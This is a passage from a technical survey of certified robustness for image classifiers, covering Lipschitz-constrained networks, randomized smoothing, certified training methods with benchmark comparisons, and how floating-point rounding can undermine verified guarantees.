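Some methods rescale a layer's weight matrix to keep its norm at most 1. Spectral normalisation divides the matrix by its largest singular value. If a layer doubles the first input and copies the second, the rescaled layer copies the first and halves the second. Later layers cannot restore the second input to its original size without exceeding norm 1. The almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layer of Prach and Lampert (2022) rescales each column separately. It divides column i by the square root of the sum of |θᵀθ|ᵢⱼ over all j, where θ is the unscaled matrix. In the example, this divides the first column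 by 2 and the second by 1, so the rescaled layer copies both inputs.

Other methods make the matrix orthogonal, so it preserves the length of every vector. One way is to train an unrestricted matrix θ and use the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal, as the layer's weights. With two inputs, this is a rotation by the angle θ₁₂ − θ₂₁. The Cayley transform also turns θ − θᵀ into an orthogonal matrix, but uses a matrix inverse instead of the exponential. Parseval networks, from 2017, only penalize the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, so their layers are only close to orthogonal and the Lipschitz constant may exceed 1.

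A ReLU has slope 0 for negative values, so it can erase differences that the linear layers preserve. Many of these networks instead use activation functions whose slope is never 0. Two examples are |z| and MinMax, which sorts two values, and ReLUs can compute both.

Convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image, are harder to constrain. One approach uses the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate small matrix for each frequency. The network can then orthogonalise these matrices, but it must compute two transforms per layer, even at test time.

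Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid convolutions. They prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image's edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each of the four directions and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

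Each training step multiplies such a matrix by the exponential of a small update, which keeps it orthogonal. Because the updates are small, a few terms of the exponential's series are usually enough. The remaining errors add up, so once per pass through the training data the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

This approach does not yet extend well to transformers, the architecture of current language models. Their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so their slope grows without limit as the input grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

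### What the constraint costs

The extra running time can be small. *Orthogonium* (2025), which presents a software library of such layers, reports a slowdown of about 10% compared with ordinary convolutions on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The larger drawback is lower accuracy, because a network with Lipschitz constant 1 cannot change its scores quickly between similar images of different classes.

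Training also has to enlarge the margins. A common loss penalises every training image whose margin is below √2·ε, the margin required to certify radius ε for a network with Lipschitz constant 1. A larger target radius therefore lowers accuracy on unperturbed images (clean accuracy). Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two ℓ2 radii below. Each pair lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

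| Network on ImageNet | Parameters | Radius 36/255 (0.14) | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3%, 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3%, 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

LipNeXt has the best results in the table, but at the smaller radius its certified accuracy is only half a percentage point above that of BRONet with generated images, a network with less than a twentieth of the parameters. At radius 1, the comparison is with a much smaller network. Scaling still helped on a subset of 400 classes, where making the layers four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not improve it.

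All these networks are far less accurate than ordinary ones. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses an unconstrained ImageNet classifier that reaches 88.6% accuracy with the help of extra training data. The accuracy gap is smaller on CIFAR-10. A standard network in the same paper reaches 95.2%, while LipNeXt reaches 85.0% without generated images and certifies 73.2% at radius 36/255. With generated images and 512 million parameters, LipNeXt reaches 92.7% and certifies 81.7%.

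The choice of layer can also raise certified accuracy at larger radii while lowering clean accuracy. At radius 108/255 on CIFAR-10, the AOL network certifies 49.0% of images, compared with 43.3% for the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, but the AOL network's clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

### Smoothing a classifier with noise

Randomized smoothing leaves the network unchanged and builds a new classifier around it. Given an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the original network, called the base classifier, is most likely to output when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate is added to x. In practice, this class is estimated by running the base classifier on many noisy copies of x and taking the most frequent output.

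The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, noise with σ = 0.25 typically has an ℓ2 length of about 14, while the certified radii are usually below 1. Random noise spreads over all directions, and a small adversarial perturbation barely changes its distribution.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this observation into an exact bound. Let p be the probability that the base classifier returns class A on the noisy input, and let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Its inverse has, for example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) = 1.96. If p is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier returns A for every perturbation with ℓ2 length below

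R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

#### Where the radius comes from

Fix a perturbation δ. The base classifier returns A on some set of inputs that has probability p under the noise centred at x. The smoothed classifier still returns A at x + δ if the same set has probability above 1/2 under the noise centred there. Nothing else is known about the set, so the proof has to consider the worst one:

1. At a point x′, the second noise density divided by the first increases with δ·(x′ − x). The worst set therefore contains the points where δ·(x′ − x) is smallest, since these lose the most probability when the noise moves. It is a half-space with its flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
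2. Measured from x in the direction of δ, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. For the half-space to have probability p, its boundary must be at distance σΦ⁻¹(p).
3. Moving the centre by δ reduces that distance by ‖δ‖, so the probability becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. This is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p).

For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. The proof depends on the base classifier only through p, so it works for networks of any size and architecture. A larger radius cannot be guaranteed from p alone, because the base classifier might be the half-space in step 1. For a linear base classifier, smoothing changes no predictions, and R is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

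#### A Lipschitz bound for any base classifier

Step 3 holds for any two points, so it also limits how fast p can change. Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives

Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ.

Swapping the two points gives the same bound in the other direction, so the function Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ. This function is positive exactly where class A has a majority. Dividing it by 1/σ gives Cohen and colleagues' radius, σΦ⁻¹(p(x)), so this radius is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Adding noise gives a known constant without restricting the network's weights, but the margin now depends on a probability that has to be estimated.

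The same argument works for more than two classes. If the runner-up class has probability q, the difference Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) has Lipschitz constant at most 2/σ, so the certified radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

### Estimating the vote

Computing p exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent class as the candidate A.
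2. Run it on n = 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns A.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new samples because the class selected in the first may have done best partly by luck. If the classifier returns A on 99,000 of the 100,000 samples, the lower bound on p is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ. If p were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 2.33σ.

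The procedure can abstain even if one class is well ahead. Suppose class A has probability 0.45 and ten other classes have 0.055 each. The formula that uses the runner-up's probability gives a radius of 0.74σ, but the procedure abstains at step 4 because A has no majority.

Sampling also limits the certified radius. If all n samples agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), the value of p at which n samples would all agree with probability α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 this is 0.999931, so the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, even if the base classifier returns A everywhere. Cohen and colleagues round this to 4σ, but reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 samples. The limit is 3.20σ with 10,000 samples and only 4.35σ with a million.

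A larger σ raises the maximum radius that can be certified, but the added noise also obscures more of the image. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5, and clean accuracy was 67%. With σ = 1, they certified 12% at radius 3, and clean accuracy was 44%.

#### The error probability and the running time

For each input, the procedure returns a radius that is too large with probability at most α. At α = 0.001, certifying 50,000 images could produce up to 50 false certificates on average. Hu and colleagues consider even this rate unsuitable for security-critical uses and add that reducing it takes far more samples. When the votes are unanimous, however, squaring the error probability at the same radius only requires doubling n, so 200,000 samples give the same 3.81σ with an error probability of one in a million.

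Running time is a more serious drawback. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single GPU, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for 50,000 images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. A user who only needs the smoothed classifier's prediction can take fewer samples. With 100 samples, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of the images, compared with 1% with 10,000 samples.

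Two papers from 2026 try to avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote and calibrates its errors on test cases. This calibration controls the error rate averaged over similar inputs, which is weaker than a guarantee for each input, particularly if an adversary chooses the inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network and reports certification almost ten times faster. A radius calculated this way is proven only if the method also bounds the approximation error.

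### The vote and the original network

A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may be more or less robust. The two-neuron network is robust at the origin for every ℓ2 radius below 1/2. With σ = 0.25, the network's predicted class at the origin gets 97.5% of the vote, and the smoothed classifier's certified radius is 0.49. With σ = 2, most noisy samples land far from the origin and the rival class gets 60% of the vote, so the smoothed classifier returns the rival class at the origin, unlike the original network.

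The opposite can also happen. In the second network built from eight 3-SAT clauses, the rival wins at (0, 0, 0), a corner of the box centred at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Suppose the network first clips its inputs to the range from 0 to 1. The rival can then win only if all three noisy inputs are below 1/16. With σ = 0.25, each input has a 0.04 probability of being that low, so the predicted class gets more than 99.99% of the vote at the centre, which gives a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 0.95.

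The corner is 0.87 from the centre, so the smoothed classifier provably keeps its class on the whole box, even at the corner where the original network predicts the rival class.

Randomized smoothing avoids the hardness result by certifying a different classifier, the majority vote of the original network's predictions on noisy copies of the input. A single satisfying assignment gives the original network an adversarial input but barely changes the vote. Certifying the vote by sampling is easier than verifying the original network exactly, and it remains practical for networks that no exact verifier could handle. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a user has to deploy the vote rather than a single run of the original network.

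### Removing the noise first

Ordinary networks perform poorly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on images with added Gaussian noise. In 2020, Salman and colleagues introduced denoised smoothing, which instead puts a second network in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the noise. The two networks together count as the base classifier, and the proof still applies because it holds for any base classifier.

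Carlini and colleagues use a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, which they learn by recovering clean images from noisy ones. The training inputs have the form √a·image + √(1 − a)·noise, where a decreases from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Dividing by √a gives the image plus noise with variance (1 − a)/a. To use the model for smoothing, they choose a so that (1 − a)/a = σ² and multiply the noisy image by √a.

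Image generation repeats the denoising step hundreds of times, but Carlini and colleagues apply it only once, which is faster and makes the classifier more accurate. They argue that accuracy improves because the first step already has all the available information about the image, while each further step adds new noise that the denoiser replaces with filled-in details, which may belong to another class.

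They certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 using publicly available models and no further training, compared with 57.0% for the best earlier result. The advantage disappeared at larger radii. At radius 3 they certified 13.1%, about ten points less than the best earlier method.

One reason is that the denoised image still differs from the original by the noise that the denoiser estimated wrongly, and this error grows with σ. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) trains the classifier to be robust to this error. For each training image, the method draws random noise, changes it slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising, and trains on the result.

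Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, reduce the computation by training a single network, first to give similar internal representations to versions of the same image with different amounts of noise, and then to classify them. They report ImageNet certified accuracy 5.3 points higher on average than that of Carlini and colleagues, with 85 times less computation. Some other diffusion methods are far slower than either. One that uses many denoising steps took 52 minutes to certify a single ImageNet image.

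### Comparing results on ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for ℓ2 perturbations. The clean accuracy is for the classifier used at radius 1.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 | Certified at 3 | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 57% | 49% | 37% | 12% | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 77.1% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 13.1% | 1,000 |
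| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 79% | 74% | 64% | 29% | 100 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 41.0% | not reported | 22.4% | not reported | not stated |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures, but they used a sample of only 100 images, which gives a standard error of almost five points at 64%. They also used a different classifier from Carlini and colleagues, so the difference between 71.1% and 74% is weak evidence about the training method. Their own comparison is more informative because it uses the same classifier throughout. In it, ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images certified 68% at radius 0.5, 59% at radius 1 and 22% at radius 3.

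Smoothing certifies far more images than Lipschitz networks at radius 1. It also certifies more at 36/255, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%, because smoothing already exceeds that figure at 0.5 and every image certified at 0.5 is also certified at smaller radii. The smoothing results depend on classifiers and denoisers trained on extra data, which may explain part of the gap. They also require at least 10,000 runs per image, compared with one for LipNeXt, whose guarantee has no sampling error.

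Cohen and colleagues note that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a radius of 1 allows a change of 255 in one pixel or of 8 in each of 1,000 pixels.

### Why smoothing is weak for ℓ∞

An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change each of the d coordinates by ε, giving it an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore certifies an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072 and √d = 55.4. An ℓ2 radius of 1 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.018, or 4.6 steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255.

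An ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d, where d is the number of input coordinates. For a 32 × 32 color image, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which is common in robustness research, therefore takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Even if the base classifier returns the right class with probability 0.99 under noise, this radius requires noise with σ = 0.75, three quarters of the range from black to white. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 coordinates, so √d is about 388 and an ℓ2 radius of 1 certifies an ℓ∞ radius of less than one brightness step (1/255).

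For Gaussian noise, no proof that uses only the vote probabilities can remove this factor, because the base classifier could be the half-space from the derivation above, with its boundary perpendicular to a perturbation that changes every coordinate equally. An ℓ∞ perturbation just larger than R/√d would then change the smoothed classifier's prediction.

In 2020, three groups proved similar limits for other noise distributions. Kumar and colleagues showed that the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d when the noise in each coordinate is drawn independently from the same distribution. Blum and colleagues showed that certifying an ℓ∞ radius ε requires noise of order ε√d in almost every coordinate. Yang and colleagues obtained the same dependence on d for methods that use only the vote probabilities.

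These limits assume that the noise an image can tolerate does not grow with d. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images can tolerate more. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with noise a quarter as strong, so the larger image can tolerate four times as much noise. Since √d is also four times larger, the certified ℓ∞ radius stays about the same.

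## Training networks that are easier to certify

Certified training chooses a network's weights so that a verifier can prove robustness with interval or linear bounds. These bounds are usually too loose to prove much about an ordinarily trained network. Unlike randomized smoothing, however, they are not inherently limited to small ℓ∞ radii on ordinary images.

Ordinary training rewards only high scores for the correct class on the training images. It does nothing to stop the bounds from widening at every layer, so many neurons can be unstable even on a small ball. Each unstable neuron loosens the relaxation and may need a split. ReluSplitter, a tool Li and Nguyen used to create problems for the 2026 verification competition, isolates this effect. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the tool makes stable neurons unstable without changing the network's output for any input. The network stays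 exactly as robust but becomes harder to verify. For example, a neuron whose pre-activation z always lies between 1 and 3 outputs z, which can be rewritten as 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), an expression with two unstable neurons.

### The worst-case loss

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. If g₁, g₂, … are the margins of the correct class over its rivals, the loss at an input is

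log(1 + e^(−g₁) + e^(−g₂) + …),

which is close to 0 when every margin is large. Robust training replaces the loss at x₀ with the highest loss anywhere in the ball around x₀, and minimises the average of this worst case over the training images. Computing the worst case exactly is as hard as finding the lowest margin, so training has to use an estimate.

Adversarial training estimates the worst-case loss over the perturbation ball from below, using the loss at a point found by attacking each training image. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in a direction that raises the loss and projects it back into the ball whenever it leaves.

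Interval training, which Gowal and colleagues introduced, computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It uses interval propagation to find a lower bound on every margin, then substitutes these bounds into the loss. Because the loss decreases as the margins grow, the result is never below the true worst case. If this upper bound is below log 2, every margin is positive throughout the ball, and the network is provably robust at that image.

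In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.4, the lowest margin around the origin is 0.2, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.60. The interval bound on the margin is −0.6, which gives a loss of 1.04. An attack that starts at the origin gets stuck there and gives a loss of 0.31.

The two estimates also affect the weights differently. Suppose training can change a weight w between 0 and 1 in

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + w·x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − w·x₂).

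The lowest margin on the ball is 1 − 2ε for every w, so adversarial training at the origin would not change w, even with a perfect attack. The interval bound is 1 − 2(1 + w)ε, so training on this bound lowers w. At w = 0, both neurons compute ReLU(x₁) and the intervals are exact. Lowering w from its original value of 1 to 0 raises the bound at ε = 0.4 from −0.6 to 0.2.

But with w = 0 the network ignores x₂. At the input (0.3, 0.9), the original margin is −0.2, so the original network predicts the rival. The new margin is 0.4, so the new network does not. If the rival is the correct class there, the training that allowed a proof at the origin has also caused an error at this input. Certified training causes such errors in real networks too, and the resulting lower accuracy on unperturbed images is its main drawback.

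*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures how tight interval bounds are on networks trained in different ways. All the methods that train with intervals, and none of the others, made the bounds much tighter. The size of the box that a method propagates during training affected tightness more than the target robustness radius did.

### Raising the radius gradually

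Interval bounds are loosest at the start of training. For deep networks without ReLUs, the same paper proves that randomly initialised weights give looser bounds as the network gets wider and deeper. Training at the full radius from the first step can therefore fail, because enormous bounds dominate the loss. A typical schedule avoids this in three phases:

1. For a few epochs, or passes through the training images, the network learns from the ordinary loss.
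2. During a ramp-up phase, the radius grows from 0 to its final value, exponentially for the first quarter of the phase and linearly after that.
3. Training continues at the full radius, usually with smaller weight updates towards the end.

During the ramp-up, which took hundreds of epochs, Gowal and colleagues minimised κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times the interval loss, and lowered κ from 1 to 0. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the ramp-up by starting with smaller weights, rescaling the pre-activations before each ReLU (batch normalisation), and penalising both wide bounds and an imbalance between active and inactive neurons. Ending training at a radius larger than the radius of interest also often raises certified accuracy.

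Theory only partly explains why this works. In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved that gradient descent on the interval loss reaches zero robust training error with high probability for a two-layer ReLU network, if the network is wide enough and the radius is small enough. The proof does not cover the deep networks and larger radii for which the schedule matters most.

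### Mixing attacks and intervals

Pure interval training often restricts the network more than robustness requires. Several newer methods therefore combine adversarial attacks with interval bounds. Their training loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates remain valid because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

SABR (Müller and colleagues, 2023) propagates intervals from only a small box inside the ball. The box has radius τε, where τ is between 0 and 1, and an attack determines its centre. In the two-neuron network with ε = 0.4 and τ = 1/4, suppose the attack finds (0.4, 0). The box has radius 0.1, so its centre is moved to (0.3, 0) to keep it inside the ball. Both pre-activations then range from 0.1 to 0.5, and the interval bound on the margin is 0, which is much closer to the true minimum of 0.2 than the bound of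 −0.6 for the whole ball.

TAPS, another method from 2023, splits the network into two parts. It propagates intervals through the first part and then runs an attack on the second, searching the box of values that the intervals allow. The attack may underestimate the worst case, which partly offsets the overestimate from the intervals.

MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes a weighted average of the interval loss L_ver and the attack loss L_adv:

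L = α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv, with α between 0 and 1.

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is interval training. In the example above, L_ver is 1.04 and L_adv is 0.31, so an α of about 0.39 would reproduce the worst-case loss of 0.60. In practice, researchers choose α by training many networks and comparing their clean and certified accuracy.

The best mixture depends strongly on the radius. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos list tuned settings for CIFAR-10 in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. At ε = 2/255, α was 0.001 or 0.002, and the radius of SABR's box was 1% to 3% of the training radius. At ε = 8/255, α was between 0.2 and 0.5, and the box's radius was 31% to 50% of the training radius. Training at the smaller ε is close to adversarial training, but a weight of 0.001 can still matter because the interval loss may be far larger than the attack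 loss.

This imbalance can also make MTL-IBP fail. On a deep toy network in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), a small α left almost only the attack loss when the interval loss was large, while a larger α made the total loss explode with the interval bounds. The initialisation and schedule described above largely prevent this by keeping the bounds small from the start.

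### Why looser bounds can train better networks

In experiments, training with linear bounds has repeatedly worked less well than training with intervals, even though linear bounds prove more on an ordinary network. Jovanović and colleagues study this paradox in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), where training with tighter relaxations gave lower certified accuracy than training with intervals.

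This is partly because the looseness of a relaxation depends on the network. Interval bounds are loose on an ordinary network, but interval training changes the weights to make the bounds much tighter, as in the example with w.

Jovanović and colleagues add that tighter relaxations can make the loss harder to minimise. Some make it discontinuous in the weights. For example, take the margin

1 + ReLU(x + b) − x/4

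for x between −1 and 1, where training can change b. The pre-activation ranges from b − 1 to b + 1. DeepPoly uses the lower line with slope 0 when b is slightly negative, which gives a bound of 0.75. When b is slightly positive, it switches to slope 1 and the bound drops to just above 0.25. The gradient gives no warning of this drop, because it describes only the slope on the current side. Intervals give 0.75 on both sides. More generally, interval bounds never jump, because they use only additions, multiplications and maxima, all of which are continuous.

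Other tight relaxations avoid jumps but are highly sensitive, meaning small changes to the weights can change the loss in complicated ways. Gradient descent may then settle in a poor local minimum, so a tight relaxation can produce a worse network than intervals even though its optimum is better.

If the shape of the loss is the obstacle, smoothing it should help. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) does this by averaging the loss over small Gaussian changes to the weights. In the example, this turns the jump at b = 0 into a continuous slope that training can use. The method differs from randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over random inputs. Loss smoothing makes optimisation easier but does not tighten the relaxation, and estimating the average loss may require several loss evaluations per training step.

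CROWN-IBP, from 2020, is a simpler compromise that combines interval bounds for the hidden neurons with linear bounds for the margins, and can shift towards pure interval bounds during the ramp-up. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos found that the best final mixture on CIFAR-10 gave substantial weight to the linear bounds at ε = 2/255 but almost none at 8/255. Tighter bounds can therefore help at a small radius, provided training can still use them, so the paradox does not mean that looser bounds are better in general.

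### Comparisons with equal tuning

New methods often look better than old ones partly because their inventors tuned them more carefully. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained the main methods with a common library, fair schedules and systematic tuning. Almost all of them improved on their published results, and the newer methods' advantage shrank considerably. Networks trained with different methods also made many of the same mistakes, and certified networks had fewer active neurons.

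CTBENCH still reports a single setting for each method, although every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos therefore used another library, CTRAIN, to search for the best settings across the whole trade-off. They trained 300 networks per method and test problem, then ran α,β-CROWN on the best ones with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table lists clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The CTRAIN results come from settings they selected for comparison with CTBENCH.

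| Method | 2/255, CTBENCH | 2/255, CTRAIN | 8/255, CTBENCH | 8/255, CTRAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 67.5%, 56.0% | 69.2%, 56.0% | 48.5%, 35.3% | 51.0%, 35.4% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6%, 57.1% | 76.3%, 60.9% | 48.3%, 32.6% | 52.5%, 34.4% |
| SABR | 77.9%, 63.6% | 80.2%, 64.4% | 52.7%, 35.3% | 56.1%, 34.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8%, 64.4% | 79.9%, 64.5% | 54.3%, 35.4% | 54.2%, 35.3% |

At 2/255, the newer methods SABR and MTL-IBP certify about eight percentage points more than pure interval training and have much higher clean accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods certify between 34% and 36% after retuning, so the newer methods have mainly improved clean accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, well-tuned interval training certifies 94.0%, slightly more than MTL-IBP's 93.7%.

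Small differences in such tables mean little, because repeating the same training with different random seeds produced standard deviations of up to 0.5 points. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos also tuned their settings on the test images for the comparison above, as is common in this field. When they instead tuned on images held out from the training set, every method had a worse trade-off at 2/255, so the published accuracies overstate how well the networks do on new images.

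### When the verifier runs out of time

The higher certified accuracy of the newer methods at 2/255 depends on branch and bound. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos retrained networks with published settings and checked them with CROWN alone, without splitting. CROWN certified 50.1% of the images for MTL-IBP and 53.2% for the older method, pure interval training. Attacks left 68.8% of the images correctly classified for MTL-IBP and 57.5% for interval training. MTL-IBP may therefore be more robust, but simple bounds are not enough to prove it. In their main comparison, complete verification averaged 47 seconds per image for MTL-IBP and 7 seconds for interval training.

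Kaulen contributed six networks trained with MTL-IBP to the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues report α,β-CROWN's results on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a standard convolutional network with seven layers, and the wide version has more filters per layer. The last column gives an upper bound on certified accuracy by counting every image that timed out as robust.

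| Data and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified | Timeouts | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
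| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Of 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, and these alone used more than 830 hours of computing time. Kaulen concludes that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck, because better training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation.

The table supports this mainly at 2/255, where two of the six networks account for 70% of the timeouts. It does not show which of these two is more robust. The standard network has higher certified accuracy, but the wide one could overtake it if enough of its unresolved images are robust. Researchers who select networks by certified accuracy may therefore favour those that are easier to verify over those that are more robust.

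At 8/255, the network limits certified accuracy more than the verifier does. A perfect verifier would add at most 1.34 percentage points for the standard CNN-7, while about 20% of the test images are correctly classified but have adversarial examples within the radius. Faster verification cannot certify those images, so progress has to come from training or a different architecture.

Shorter time limits are enough for comparing training methods. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos reduced the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds and still identified nearly the same best settings. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, this cut the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours. They suggest designing training methods that produce networks that are quick to verify, instead of raising time limits further to certify a few more images.

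### What provability costs

Networks trained only to withstand attacks do much better under attack at the larger radius, 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that a CIFAR-10 network kept about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, while the certified CNN-7 in the table reaches 35.49%. The 74% is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower it. Bartoldson and colleagues also used a much larger network and synthetic training images, so the need for a proof does not explain the whole difference.

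Loose verification explains little of it. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos attacked an MTL-IBP network that they had retrained for 8/255 with published settings, it classified only 38.1% of the images correctly. So the certified network lacks robustness that adversarial training can apparently provide, at least against known attacks. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* finds a similar loss of robustness in a direct comparison. Choosing α to tighten the interval bounds can give much lower accuracy under attack than α = 0, although choosing it for accuracy under attack can improve on α = 0.

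## Rounding errors, verifier bugs and checkable proofs

The theorems behind these certificates describe networks that compute with real numbers, but deployed networks and most verifiers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. A theorem can therefore be correct while the deployed network behaves differently. The verifier's calculations can also contain rounding errors, and its code can contain bugs.

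### How rounding can change a class

Single precision, a common number format for neural networks, keeps 24 significant binary digits. It cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 exactly, so a program rounds the sum to 2²⁴. Adding 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0, while adding 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ first gives the correct answer, 1.

Suppose the two-neuron network computes the predicted class's constant score of 1 as this sum. In real arithmetic the score is still 1, so the network is still robust at ε = 0.4. Double precision, with 53 binary digits, also gives 1 in either order. But a single-precision program that adds from left to right gives the predicted class a score of 0. The rival class then scores higher on three quarters of the ball and ties on the rest.

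The order of addition affects rounding, and it depends on the hardware and the software library. An attacker could exploit this to build a network that behaves well wherever a buyer is likely to test it and changes its answers only in one particular deployment. A verifier that reasons about real arithmetic cannot detect this, however carefully it handles its own rounding, because its theorem is about the network computed without rounding, and the deployed network rounds.

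Solvers can also introduce errors. A linear-programming solver typically stops when changing any variable by one unit would improve the objective by less than a small tolerance, such as 10⁻⁶. Suppose a variable can range from 0 to a million, and the margin falls by 5 × 10⁻⁷ per unit. The solver may stop at a margin of 0.2, although the true minimum is −0.3.

### Inputs that contradict a proof

In ordinary networks rounding errors are tiny, so they matter only where the lowest margin is close to zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases. They tested MIPVerify, the integer-programming verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on an MNIST network at ε = 0.1 and a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255:

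1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. Reducing the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ made the verifier answer "not robust".
2. They used MIPVerify to find an input in the ball where the margin is almost as low as possible.
3. They changed patches of this input at random, by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, and kept the changes that lowered the margin computed by the deployed program.

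Such small changes barely affect the exact margin, but they shift the rounding errors almost at random. If the computed margin becomes negative, the program misclassifies the input, even though MIPVerify had ruled out any such misclassification.

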